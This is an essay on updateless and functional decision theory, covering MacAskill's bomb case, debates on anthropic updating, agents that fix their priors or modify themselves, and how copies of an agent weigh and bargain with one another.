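In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case where following an earlier policy looks disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

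Under functional decision theory, the agent should take Left. If its decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should take Right.

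Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing *D* dollars. Always taking Right costs $100, and always taking Left costs an average of *D*/10²⁴ dollars, so Left is the better policy unless *D* is above 10²⁶. A defender of the theory can say that MacAskill is criticising a good betting strategy because it sometimes loses. But the agent can already see the bomb, so if it takes Left this time, it will burn to death.

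Dai pointed out that the best policy also depends on what the simulated copy sees. Suppose the agent takes Left whenever Left is empty, and has to decide what to do if it sees a bomb:

| What the simulated copy sees in Left | Result of "Right if there is a bomb" | Result of "Left even if there is a bomb" |
|---|---|---|
| **No bomb** | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ cases | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases |
| **A bomb** | Pays $100 in almost every case | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases |

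If the simulation sees no bomb, UDT agrees with the intuitive answer that the agent should take Right, because an agent that sees a bomb must be the real one, facing a rare mistake.

If the simulation sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent can reason that if it is the simulation, it will end as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will burn it, so it takes Right, however likely it thinks it is to be the simulation. UDT takes Left, because it counts the real person's $100 whichever of them is choosing. Dai thinks this version of MacAskill's argument succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have selfish values of this kind, but not as a theory for AIs, since there seems to be no reason to give an AI such values.

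A commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes, so the intuition in favour of Right reflects a failure to make a useful commitment. Dai answered that the person could accept this and still say that Right is rational given their values, since they made no commitment. Dai did not know how to rebut that without showing that the values are wrong.

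The commenter then proposed that the person could fix their values on seeing the bomb, by adopting UDT with a utility function that gives weight only to copies who failed to commit and saw the bomb. This utility function is a function of uncentred worlds, and the commenter expected UDT to recommend Right when using it.

Whether it does depends on how good the person's life is. Let *V* be the value of that life after paying the $100, and −*B* the value of burning. Under a policy of taking Right, a real person almost always sees the bomb and pays, so the policy is worth about *V*. Under a policy of taking Left, a real person sees the bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so the policy is worth −*B*/10²⁴, which is close to 0. Right is better if *V* is positive, as it is in MacAskill's story. But it is better because the policy makes it likely that somebody who counts will exist, not because burning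 is terrible. If the person's life were slightly worse than nothing, the same weights would favour Left. To avoid this, the person would also have to fix their probabilities after seeing the bomb, when they are certain it is there.

Dai saw nothing wrong with the proposal, but said that anyone who adopted it would stop being indexically selfish and become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. For example, if a machine later copied them, both copies would have seen the bomb, so each would care about the other as much as about itself. A person might want to think for a long time before making such a change, and until they made it, UDT would not fit their values. Without technology for editing minds, they probably could not make the change binding.

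### The case for continuing to update

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2024 essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends people who do not fix their probabilities. It mainly argues against the claim that updating must be a mistake if it leads to a predictable loss, as when Sleeping Beauty accepts one bet on Sunday and another on waking that together cost her $5 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni distinguishes the case where Beauty can commit herself on Sunday from the case where she cannot. If she can, she has no new evidence to update on, sees that the two bets together are sure to lose money, and commits to taking only the first. If she cannot, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and takes the second bet because it looks good. She never chooses the pair, and the sure loss is visible only from a standpoint she does not have when she decides, so in DiGiovanni's view it gives her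 no reason to decide differently. In the same way, someone who can commit to paying Omega should do so, but someone who is "born into" the problem need not pay. DiGiovanni accepts that he cannot refute anyone who takes ex ante optimality as a basic principle, but denies that the betting argument gives others a reason to adopt it.

He credits this line of thought to Brian Hedden. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what they believe at other times, and that people should treat the beliefs of their past and future selves as they would other people's. One of his arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and builds duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. If we know each duplicate's evidence, we know what each should believe, even if we cannot say which, if either, is the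 original woman. Hedden concludes that standards of rationality should not refer to personal identity over time.

On this view, predictable losses are like the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a woman gives E a probability of 0.5 and H a probability of 0.75 given E, but will give H a probability of only 0.65 if she learns E. A bookmaker can offer her bets that look fair at each time, with a cent added to make her accept, and take $5 from her whatever happens. Her earlier and later selves each prefer to accept their own bets whatever the other does, although each would judge itself better off if neither accepted. Hedden notes that two prisoners can end up in this position without either being irrational, so the betting argument depends on the assumption that one person's selves differ from separate people in this respect.

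Hedden has applied the same reasoning to changes in values, using Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to donate regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer no donations to two that cancel out. Hedden does not think this makes either self irrational, because neither can choose the whole sequence. Two copies are in much the same position if they stop caring about each other when they learn their numbers. The comparison is weaker if the copies' decisions are linked, since identical players in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to cooperate.

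In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni adds that intending to do something does not commit a person to doing it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a person can take a large open box alone or take a small one as well, and the large box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected them to leave the small one. A person who can bind their later self to leaving the small box should do so. But merely intending to leave it does not bind the later self, any more than declaring support for a social norm binds other people. DiGiovanni grants that people often follow through on plans to go to the gym or keep a secret, but he says this is because either nothing relevant has changed by the time they act, or momentum and conscience have made the plan easier to follow. He worries that people who believe they have committed themselves to ignoring new evidence suffer the disadvantages of ignoring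 it without getting the benefits. In some anthropic puzzles, such as the incubator, there was never an earlier self who could have wanted a commitment.

Declining to update can also lead to ex ante losses. In an example DiGiovanni adapts from Joe Carlsmith, ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Suppose everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who sees a red jacket, but still gives heads a probability of ½ because somebody would have had one either way, values the bet at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2 and accepts. Before the toss, the same policy was worth

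½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25.

A person who updates on having a red jacket gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses. A selfish person who chooses a policy in advance also refuses, so the example counts against combining probabilities that haven't been updated with choices made one at a time, not against UDT.

Philosophers dispute whether Hedden is right to judge people only at single times. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some norms of rationality govern processes, which take time, and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine such norms. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more fundamental requirements that apply at a single time.

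Dai asked DiGiovanni why the selves should disagree. If a person cares only about the real world, their later self knows more about which world that is, so it seems odd for the earlier self to want to overrule it. DiGiovanni answered with Parfit's hitchhiker, whom a driver rescues from the desert only if the driver predicts that he will pay on reaching town. In the desert, the hitchhiker is better off being someone who would pay, but once in town he is better off keeping his money. Dai thought the conflict would make more sense if the two selves had different values, each caring only about the worlds still possible for it. A person like that would be the narrowing agent again, which Dai finds a strange way to be altruistic.

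### Which prior to keep

Dai questioned *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* on the grounds that updating would be rare, because most agents would descend from ones that had given up both updating and their indexical values. An agent might not want to tie its successor to a particular policy if it expected the successor to have more computing power and find a better policy itself, but it might still make this change.

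DiGiovanni agreed that agents should change themselves in this way, but said that they should fix the prior they have at the time of the change. That prior already reflects everything they have learned, so the argument is no reason for them to regret having updated before. Dai allowed that updating might be correct for agents with indexical values, and that we might happen to be among the few who have them, but said it would then be puzzling that such values were so rare if they were correct. DiGiovanni did not see why their rarity should affect what he values, since he does not care about worlds that do not exist. DiGiovanni's position is stronger. If indexical values are rare because earlier agents removed them for their own benefit, their rarity is little evidence about whether someone who still has them is making a mistake.

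Dai's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose a person is not yet sure that they should stop updating. They resolve that if they ever decide to stop, they will adopt the prior they have today, not the one they have when they decide. When they do decide, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the issue, and that it was only an accident that they did not. Nothing seems to prevent them from correcting that accident by adopting the prior they had at fifteen.

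The choice of date can change what the person does. Suppose they learned at sixteen that Omega's coin had landed heads, and Omega now asks them for $100. They refuse if they use the prior they have today, which gives tails a probability of 0, but they pay if they use the prior they had at fifteen, which gives it a probability of ½.

DiGiovanni replied that he has no mistake to correct from his current perspective. Only a hypothetical predecessor who had to choose a plan before knowing who he would be would see a mistake, and DiGiovanni does not share that predecessor's perspective. He also doubted that returning to an old prior would secure cooperation with agents who were once in a similar position, because their decisions would no longer be closely correlated with his. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for people who already think they should choose a policy ex ante, since they need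 to say which ex ante standpoint they mean.

Hedden thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. On this view, there is a single rational prior, and at any time a person should have the probabilities that result from conditioning it on all their evidence. The fifteen-year-old and the adult would share that prior and differ only in how much they had learned, so an agent could avoid picking a date by going back to the prior and setting aside all its evidence. But this view is about beliefs, and even if there is only one rational prior, there may be many reasonable ways to weight people. The agent would still have to decide whether to use the weights it had at fifteen.

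Going back further can also mean relying on worse judgement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computing power may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs, because it has not had time to think. A policy that looks best by those beliefs may be a bad one. They illustrate how they want such an agent to behave with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

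If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the tosses showed. UDT with a good prior chooses correctly in both cases, so an agent with such a prior loses nothing by going back to it. An agent with a bad prior might misjudge which case it was in.

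### When an agent keeps its own decision procedure

Demski and colleagues also prove several results about when a UDT agent would want to modify itself. They describe the agent by a prior *p*, a utility *u* and a policy that gives a response to each observation. Some actions, called self-modifying, force the agent to respond to certain later observations in certain ways. Every policy that includes such actions has an "effective" policy that produces the same outward behaviour without them.

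The simplest result is that the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. This result assumes fairness, meaning that expected utility depends only on the effective policy and not on how the agent reaches its decisions. Any self-modifying policy then has the same value as its effective policy, which the agent could follow without modifying itself.

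Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict. Dai's original version of UDT, which optimises one response at a time, is more realistic in this respect but can get stuck with a bad policy. One theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good. The agent then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but this result follows mostly from the assumption.

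Another theorem reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about how the agent reasons. The agent knows that it will choose by this version of UDT, but not what it will choose. Each self-modification changes only one response and cannot trigger another. The theorem still makes an assumption about coordination, and it also assumes that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and regard the assumption as a weakness of the proof.

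All these results use a single *u* and a single *p* for every observation. This allows any fixed weights, however unequal, including those of an agent that has frozen a description of its present self. It does not allow indexical utility, which would require a different function *u*ₒ for each observation *o*. The egoist who is about to be copied has this kind of utility. It prefers a policy of giving but expects that the copy facing the choice will take, so it strictly prefers an action that forces that copy to give. Although the world in this example is perfectly fair, the proof fails because the original and the copy evaluate the same policies with different utilities.

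The theorems also don't determine when an agent should fix its weights. One agent might fix its values at fifteen, another might fix them after seeing the bomb, and a third might restore the values it had before its first observation. Each would have a single utility function and a single prior from then on. If the other assumptions hold, none would strictly prefer to change itself again, even though they would treat their copies very differently.

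## Copies in different positions: bargaining and equal concern

An agent that fixes its weights must decide how much to care about each position a copy might occupy. Selfish copies can avoid this question while they all receive the same input, because they have to act alike. As Armstrong points out, two agents that follow identical strategies cannot expect to gain at each other's expense. Once the copies receive different inputs, a policy can require one copy to sacrifice for another, so they have something to bargain over.

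### A game between two numbered copies

If two copies play the prisoner's dilemma from identical rooms, with the same payoffs as before, their best shared policy is to cooperate. Choosing at random does not help, because if each copy cooperates with probability *p*, each gets 1 + *p* on average, which is highest when *p* is 1.

Now put the numbers 1 and 2 on the doors. A policy can give each number its own instruction, so one copy can defect while the other cooperates. Let copy 1's welfare have weight *w* and copy 2's have weight 1 − *w*:

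| Policy | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Weighted value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only copy 2 defects** | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − *w*) | *w* is below 1/3 |
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 2 | *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| **Only copy 1 defects** | 3 | 0 | 3*w* | *w* is above 2/3 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

When *w* is 0, only copy 2 counts, so copy 1 should cooperate while copy 2 defects. This remains the best policy until *w* reaches 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, both copies should cooperate, and above 2/3, copy 1 should defect while copy 2 cooperates. Both copies should therefore cooperate even with unequal weights, as long as neither copy counts more than twice as much as the other.

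A selfish copy 1 wants the best policy for *w* = 1, and a selfish copy 2 wants the best policy for *w* = 0. Each wants to defect while the other cooperates. If each protects itself, both defect, which is not the best policy for any value of *w*.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal results. Suppose copy 2 would get 5, instead of 3, by defecting alone. The policy in which copy 1 cooperates and copy 2 defects is then worth 5(1 − *w*), which is more than 2 whenever *w* is below 3/5. With equal weights it is worth 2½, so an agent that cares equally about both copies will choose it, even though copy 1 gets nothing. A selfish copy 1 would never agree to this in a negotiation, since it can get at least 1 by defecting.

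### The weights a common ancestor would choose

Suppose an egoist is about to become the two copies and thinks it has a probability *q* of waking as copy 1. A policy that gives the copies *u*₁ and *u*₂ is worth *qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂ to the egoist, so *q* plays the same role as *w*. If *q* is ½, the egoist wants both copies to cooperate in the original game, for the same reason it wanted one copy to give up 1 unit so that the other could have 2. If *q* is 0.9, it wants copy 1 to defect and copy 2 to cooperate. The egoist weights the copies equally only if it thinks it is equally likely to wake as either, so common ancestry alone does not produce equal weights.

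The economist John Harsanyi made a similar argument about whole societies in the 1950s. He imagined an impartial observer who ranks social arrangements while assuming an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. For a fixed population, that means giving everyone's utility the same weight.

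The ancestor resembles Harsanyi's observer in a society of two, but has a stronger motive because it expects to live with the result of a lottery that Harsanyi's observer only imagines. The copies also begin with the same tastes, which makes their utilities easier to compare.

Both arguments are weakest in assuming equal chances. Rawls denied that people behind his veil of ignorance would have any basis for assigning equal probabilities to the positions they might occupy. The ancestor may also lack such a basis, and if it identifies with its current body, it will not think the chances are equal.

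The argument weakens further when no ancestor existed, as in the incubator. Armstrong's principles let agents with shared preferences reason as if they had an ancestor, but they do not let an ancestor bind successors whose preferences differ from its own. An ancestor of selfish copies would have to reprogram or otherwise restrict them. Copies without an ancestor can appeal only to the idea that an ancestor would have wanted them to cooperate, and a selfish copy that knows its number can reply that it had no ancestor. UDT can still give the copies equal weights, but the weights then need some other justification.

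A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* proposed a way for agents to take an ancestor's point of view even if they have no ancestor. In the commenter's scenario, an agent has just woken up and has not yet observed the world or its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent can commit to cooperating with everyone who has ever been in the same situation. The commenter expected such commitments to raise total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility. For example, they would stop an agent from killing another in its sleep to steal five dollars, because the victim would lose more than the killer gained.

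The proposal also applies to agents that aren't copies, since agents with quite different values could all make the commitment. But it works only for agents that go through such a moment of ignorance, or that have some reason to act as if they had. An agent that has always known its utility function is in the same position as the selfish copy that has always known its number. The agents would also need a common scale for utility to tell which commitments raised the total.

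Software often has something like an ancestor in whoever wrote it. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, considers two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Conitzer suggests that each should drive defensively even from a selfish point of view, because the other car runs the same algorithm. He adds that the company designing the algorithm has the power to commit all its cars in advance "and might as well use it".

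This reasoning is enough when the cars are in interchangeable positions. If one car would lose much more than the other by giving way, the designer must decide how to weigh their passengers. Conitzer notes that owners may expect their cars to put the owners' safety first. He also describes a way to set weights by asking several people about trade-offs, such as whether saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. One person's answers are consistent only if the exchange rates multiply, so if one unit of A is worth *x* units of B, and one unit of B is worth *y* units of C, then one unit of A must be worth *xy* units of C. A designer could combine such answers into weights without imagining an ancestor, but a selfish copy would have no more reason than before to accept those weights.

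### Linkings that make themselves true

Copies without a common ancestor might still cooperate by adopting the same belief about how their decisions are related. Armstrong introduces the idea with an imaginary brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor would want all its successors to have it. A shared belief can have the same effect as the brand.

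Armstrong calls a linking "self-confirming" if the agents will make it true whenever they both believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will make the same choice" is self-confirming, because if both agents believe it, they will both cooperate. "We will make opposite choices" is not self-confirming, because if both agents believe it, each will defect, expecting the other to cooperate, and their choices will be the same.

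Agents that follow anthropic decision theory adopt such linkings with one another even if they are not identical. In Armstrong's example, two copies devoted to the same cause can buy the ticket that pays £1 on tails, which he calls a coupon. Each copy has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because it likes the colour, and neither cares whether the other enjoys the colour.

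Without the extra 5p, both copies would buy at any price below two-thirds of a pound. The assumption that they will make the same decision is therefore self-confirming if the price is below about 66.7p or above about 71.7p. Between those prices, they cannot safely assume this, because if both did, a copy that liked the colour might buy while one without that preference refused. According to Armstrong, neither copy buys in this range because neither assumes that the other will make the same decision, so their decisions still match.

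The linking leaves little to argue about here because the copies want almost the same thing. In the numbered prisoner's dilemma, selfish copies have several self-confirming linkings to choose from:

| The copies believe that either both will defect, or ... | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **both will cooperate** | 2 | 2 |
| **copy 1 will cooperate 80% of the time and copy 2 always will** | 2.2 | 1.6 |
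| **copy 2 will cooperate 80% of the time and copy 1 always will** | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Each of these is better for both copies than mutual defection, so each linking would come true if both copies believed it. But copy 1 prefers the second row and copy 2 prefers the third. Armstrong recognises that agents in different positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so the decision becomes a negotiation. He accepts that his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, method for dividing those gains. He assumes there is one, because the Sleeping Beauty problem does not depend on the details.

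No fixed weight makes the 80% agreement in the second row the only optimal policy. The agreement is optimal only when *w* is exactly 2/3, and at that weight the agent is indifferent between it, mutual cooperation and having copy 1 always defect.

Vanessa Kosoy has sketched a procedure, "infra-Bayesian haggling", that could settle such disputes. Each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. Two very similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma both end up cooperating. If they lower their demands at somewhat different speeds, one may always cooperate while the other sometimes defects, as in the 80% agreement. Agents that differ too much may both defect. The slower agent can get a better deal, so the result isn't necessarily fair. Kosoy had not yet published the theory, and she corrected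 some of her early claims about it during the discussion.

A small difference between programs can matter even in a symmetrical game. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares two formulations of UDT and functional decision theory. Under the evidential formulation, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar program will do. Under the other, it asks what would follow if its own algorithm gave a different output. The essay argues that realistic twins, whose algorithms are similar but not identical, reliably cooperate only under the evidential formulation. An agent using the other formulation may treat its twin's output as unaffected by its own choice.

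### Agents that care about which computations run

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, develops a theory in which copies already care about one another. A physicalist agent regards itself as a program that the universe may or may not run, whereas most formal models of agents begin by separating the agent from its environment. What a physicalist agent values depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results.

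The universe runs a computation if and only if something in the physical world depends on its result. For example, entering 7 × 9 into a working calculator makes the universe run that multiplication, and so does arranging 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. In the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory, the agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set.

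A selfish physicalist agent cares only about its own observations. In the theory's terms, it cares which observations the universe runs its program on. It does not care where the program runs, and nothing marks one run of the program as "me". In a 2023 comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy wrote that such agents have indexical values of a sort, but that copies existing at the same time "all value each other symmetrically".

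Kosoy did not think this ruled out the theory as a model of human values. She argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so people who do not care about them are being irrational. She compared them to people who discount the future inconsistently, like someone who plans to wait for the larger amount of chocolate but changes their mind as the date approaches. Kosoy expects rational agents to negotiate with themselves to resolve conflicts both between their selves at different times and between copies in different places.

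In a negotiation, however, each side needs something to offer. If only one copy can help the other, and that copy already knows its position, it has nothing to gain from a deal.

An agent can also value its copies symmetrically without adding up their welfare. In Kosoy and Appel's version of selfishness, the best-off copy alone determines how good an outcome is. In the numbered prisoner's dilemma, the best-off copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 3 if one defects alone, so the agent wants one copy to exploit the other and does not mind which. Both copies agree on this policy, but an ancestor with an equal chance of becoming either of them would reject it.

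### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy considers the theory's monotonicity principle a much more serious problem than symmetry. Under this principle, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, seeing a warm room and seeing a cold one. Having neither experience must then be the worst outcome, and having both must be at least as good as having either alone, however unpleasant the cold room is.

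For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst outcome and that an extra copy never does harm, even if the copy suffers. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything. People seem to have preferences that conflict with this, since they can imagine lives worse than death.

The principle follows from how the theory treats what the agent doesn't know. A closer look at the physical world might always reveal more computations, so under the original theory the agent can establish that the universe runs a computation but can never rule it out. The agent also plans for the worst case, and if running some computation would be bad, the worst case is that the universe already runs it. The agent therefore sees no benefit in preventing it.

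In 2023 Kosoy saw three main ways to resolve the problem. Theorists could look for a different mathematical rule connecting physics with computations. They could accept that people are not physicalist agents and model them in the older way, with a boundary between agent and environment. Or they could accept that experiences worse than death do not matter or do not exist, and that only a person's best-off copy counts. Kosoy disliked the last option but had not ruled it out.

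*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) takes the first approach. Its new rule can represent the hypothesis that the universe does not run a given program, which removes the monotonicity principle. However, a more precise hypothesis about the world can now add possibilities about which computations run, when one would expect it only to remove them. Kosoy and Appel had originally considered a similar repair and expected it to interfere with learning. The connection with learning theory remains the largest gap in the newer essay.

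Without monotonicity, a selfish agent with several copies can have many kinds of utility function and need not judge an outcome by its best-off copy. Kosoy had anticipated that such a repair might make anthropic questions a matter of preference again. The theory then no longer determines how copies should share gains, so somebody has to choose the weights.

Some oddities would remain even for an agent that added up the value of its experiences. In the theory, it matters whether the universe runs a program on certain observations, but not how many times. In the incubator, the two people on tails are in identical rooms and have the same observations, so their gain counts once and the agent pays up to 1/2 for a ticket. If one room has a green door and the other a white one, and the only person on heads is equally likely to be behind either, the two people on tails have different observations.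 Both gains then count, and the agent pays up to 2/3. It is hard to see why door colour should matter so much.

Dai was not persuaded that Kosoy's work had solved these problems. Dai had read only informal accounts of the mathematics, but had often seen philosophical approaches run into new difficulties when they seemed close to a solution. Dai also thought an arbitrary choice of prior for haggling would be unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that the prior is subjective and that no prior is best in every universe. Dai's complaint about arbitrariness has some merit for copies in different positions, because an agent's prior can affect how quickly it lowers its demands and therefore how much it gets.

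Dai's earlier worry also remained, because treating anthropic questions as questions of preference does not show which preferences are right.

### Favouring the original

One reader of Dai's list suggested the simpler rule that an agent should follow the original's interests whenever it does not know whether it is the original or a copy. This rule gives the original a fixed weight of 1 and its copies a weight of 0, so UDT can use it.

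The rule can explain why a selfish agent would pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts the agent by simulating it. The agent that Omega asks for $100 might be the original, after the coin has landed heads, or a simulation that Omega is running because the coin landed tails. The original gains far more on tails than it loses on heads, so an agent that cares only about the original should pay. But if Omega can predict the agent without simulating it, the agent being asked must be the original, and the rule gives it no reason to pay if it updates on its evidence.

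In the numbered prisoner's dilemma, the rule tells the original to defect and the duplicate to cooperate, and both will do so because they share the same weights. The original still counts as selfish in the everyday sense, as the reader thought an agent with this rule might. But a duplicate that knows it is the duplicate accepts 0 so that the original can have 3.

Another reader doubted that there is always an original. The first reader suggested using the rule when there is one, and otherwise asking whom the original would have named as its successor if it had foreseen the situation. A person who expected to divide into two equally good successors, with an equal chance of becoming either, would presumably name both and give them equal weight. The fallback then relies on the same assumption of equal chances as the ancestor argument.

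### A minority in red rooms

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* poses a puzzle in which members of a population are randomly paired to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Most use UDT or something close to it, a few use causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which kind of partner they have. The UDT agents cooperate because their partners probably reason as they do, but the causal decision theorists defect and do better.

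Perhaps UDT agents could exploit one another in the same way. Suppose that everyone uses UDT, but 99% of them are in blue rooms and 1% are in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they are in a different situation from the majority and can defect together:

| Policy | Average in red rooms | Average in blue rooms | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone cooperates** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
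| **Only red rooms defect** | 2.98 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| **Everyone defects** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agents in blue rooms lose slightly when the minority defects, but they would lose far more by defecting in return, because most of their partners are also in blue rooms. The same reasoning applies to any group smaller than half the population. One commenter on Dai's puzzle made a similar point about two groups that each try to maximise their own average score. The smaller group does better because members of the larger group care about more of the people they meet.

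Dai objected that the puzzle cannot be only about numbers. A few UDT agents among many causal decision theorists have no advantage, because the majority defects anyway. The commenter replied that the comparison should be between two groups that can each coordinate internally but care only about their own members. This comparison describes the red and blue rooms well, but it assumes each group has its own utility function.

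If all the agents share one utility function, the best policy depends on the weight of each colour. Let *v* be the red rooms' share of the total weight. If only the agents in red rooms defect, the weighted utility is 2.98*v* + 1.98(1 − *v*), or 1.98 + *v*, compared with 2 if everyone cooperates. Defection in the red rooms is therefore better only if *v* is above 2%. The red rooms contain 1% of the agents, so everyone should cooperate if all agents have equal weight. For defection to be better, each agent in a red room would have to count slightly more than twice as much as an agent in a blue room.

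Agents in red rooms could not defect under UDT even if they had known their room's colour from the start, because UDT's prior cannot include the belief "I am in a red room". The prior assigns probabilities to uncentred worlds, and every such world here contains both red and blue rooms. Adding that belief would amount to giving the red rooms all the weight, and the agents in blue rooms would then have different values from the agents in red ones.

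The proposal faces a further difficulty if every agent has its own serial number, because each then belongs to an identifiable minority of one. If belonging to such a minority were a good enough reason to defect, all of them would defect and get 1, when they could have had 2.
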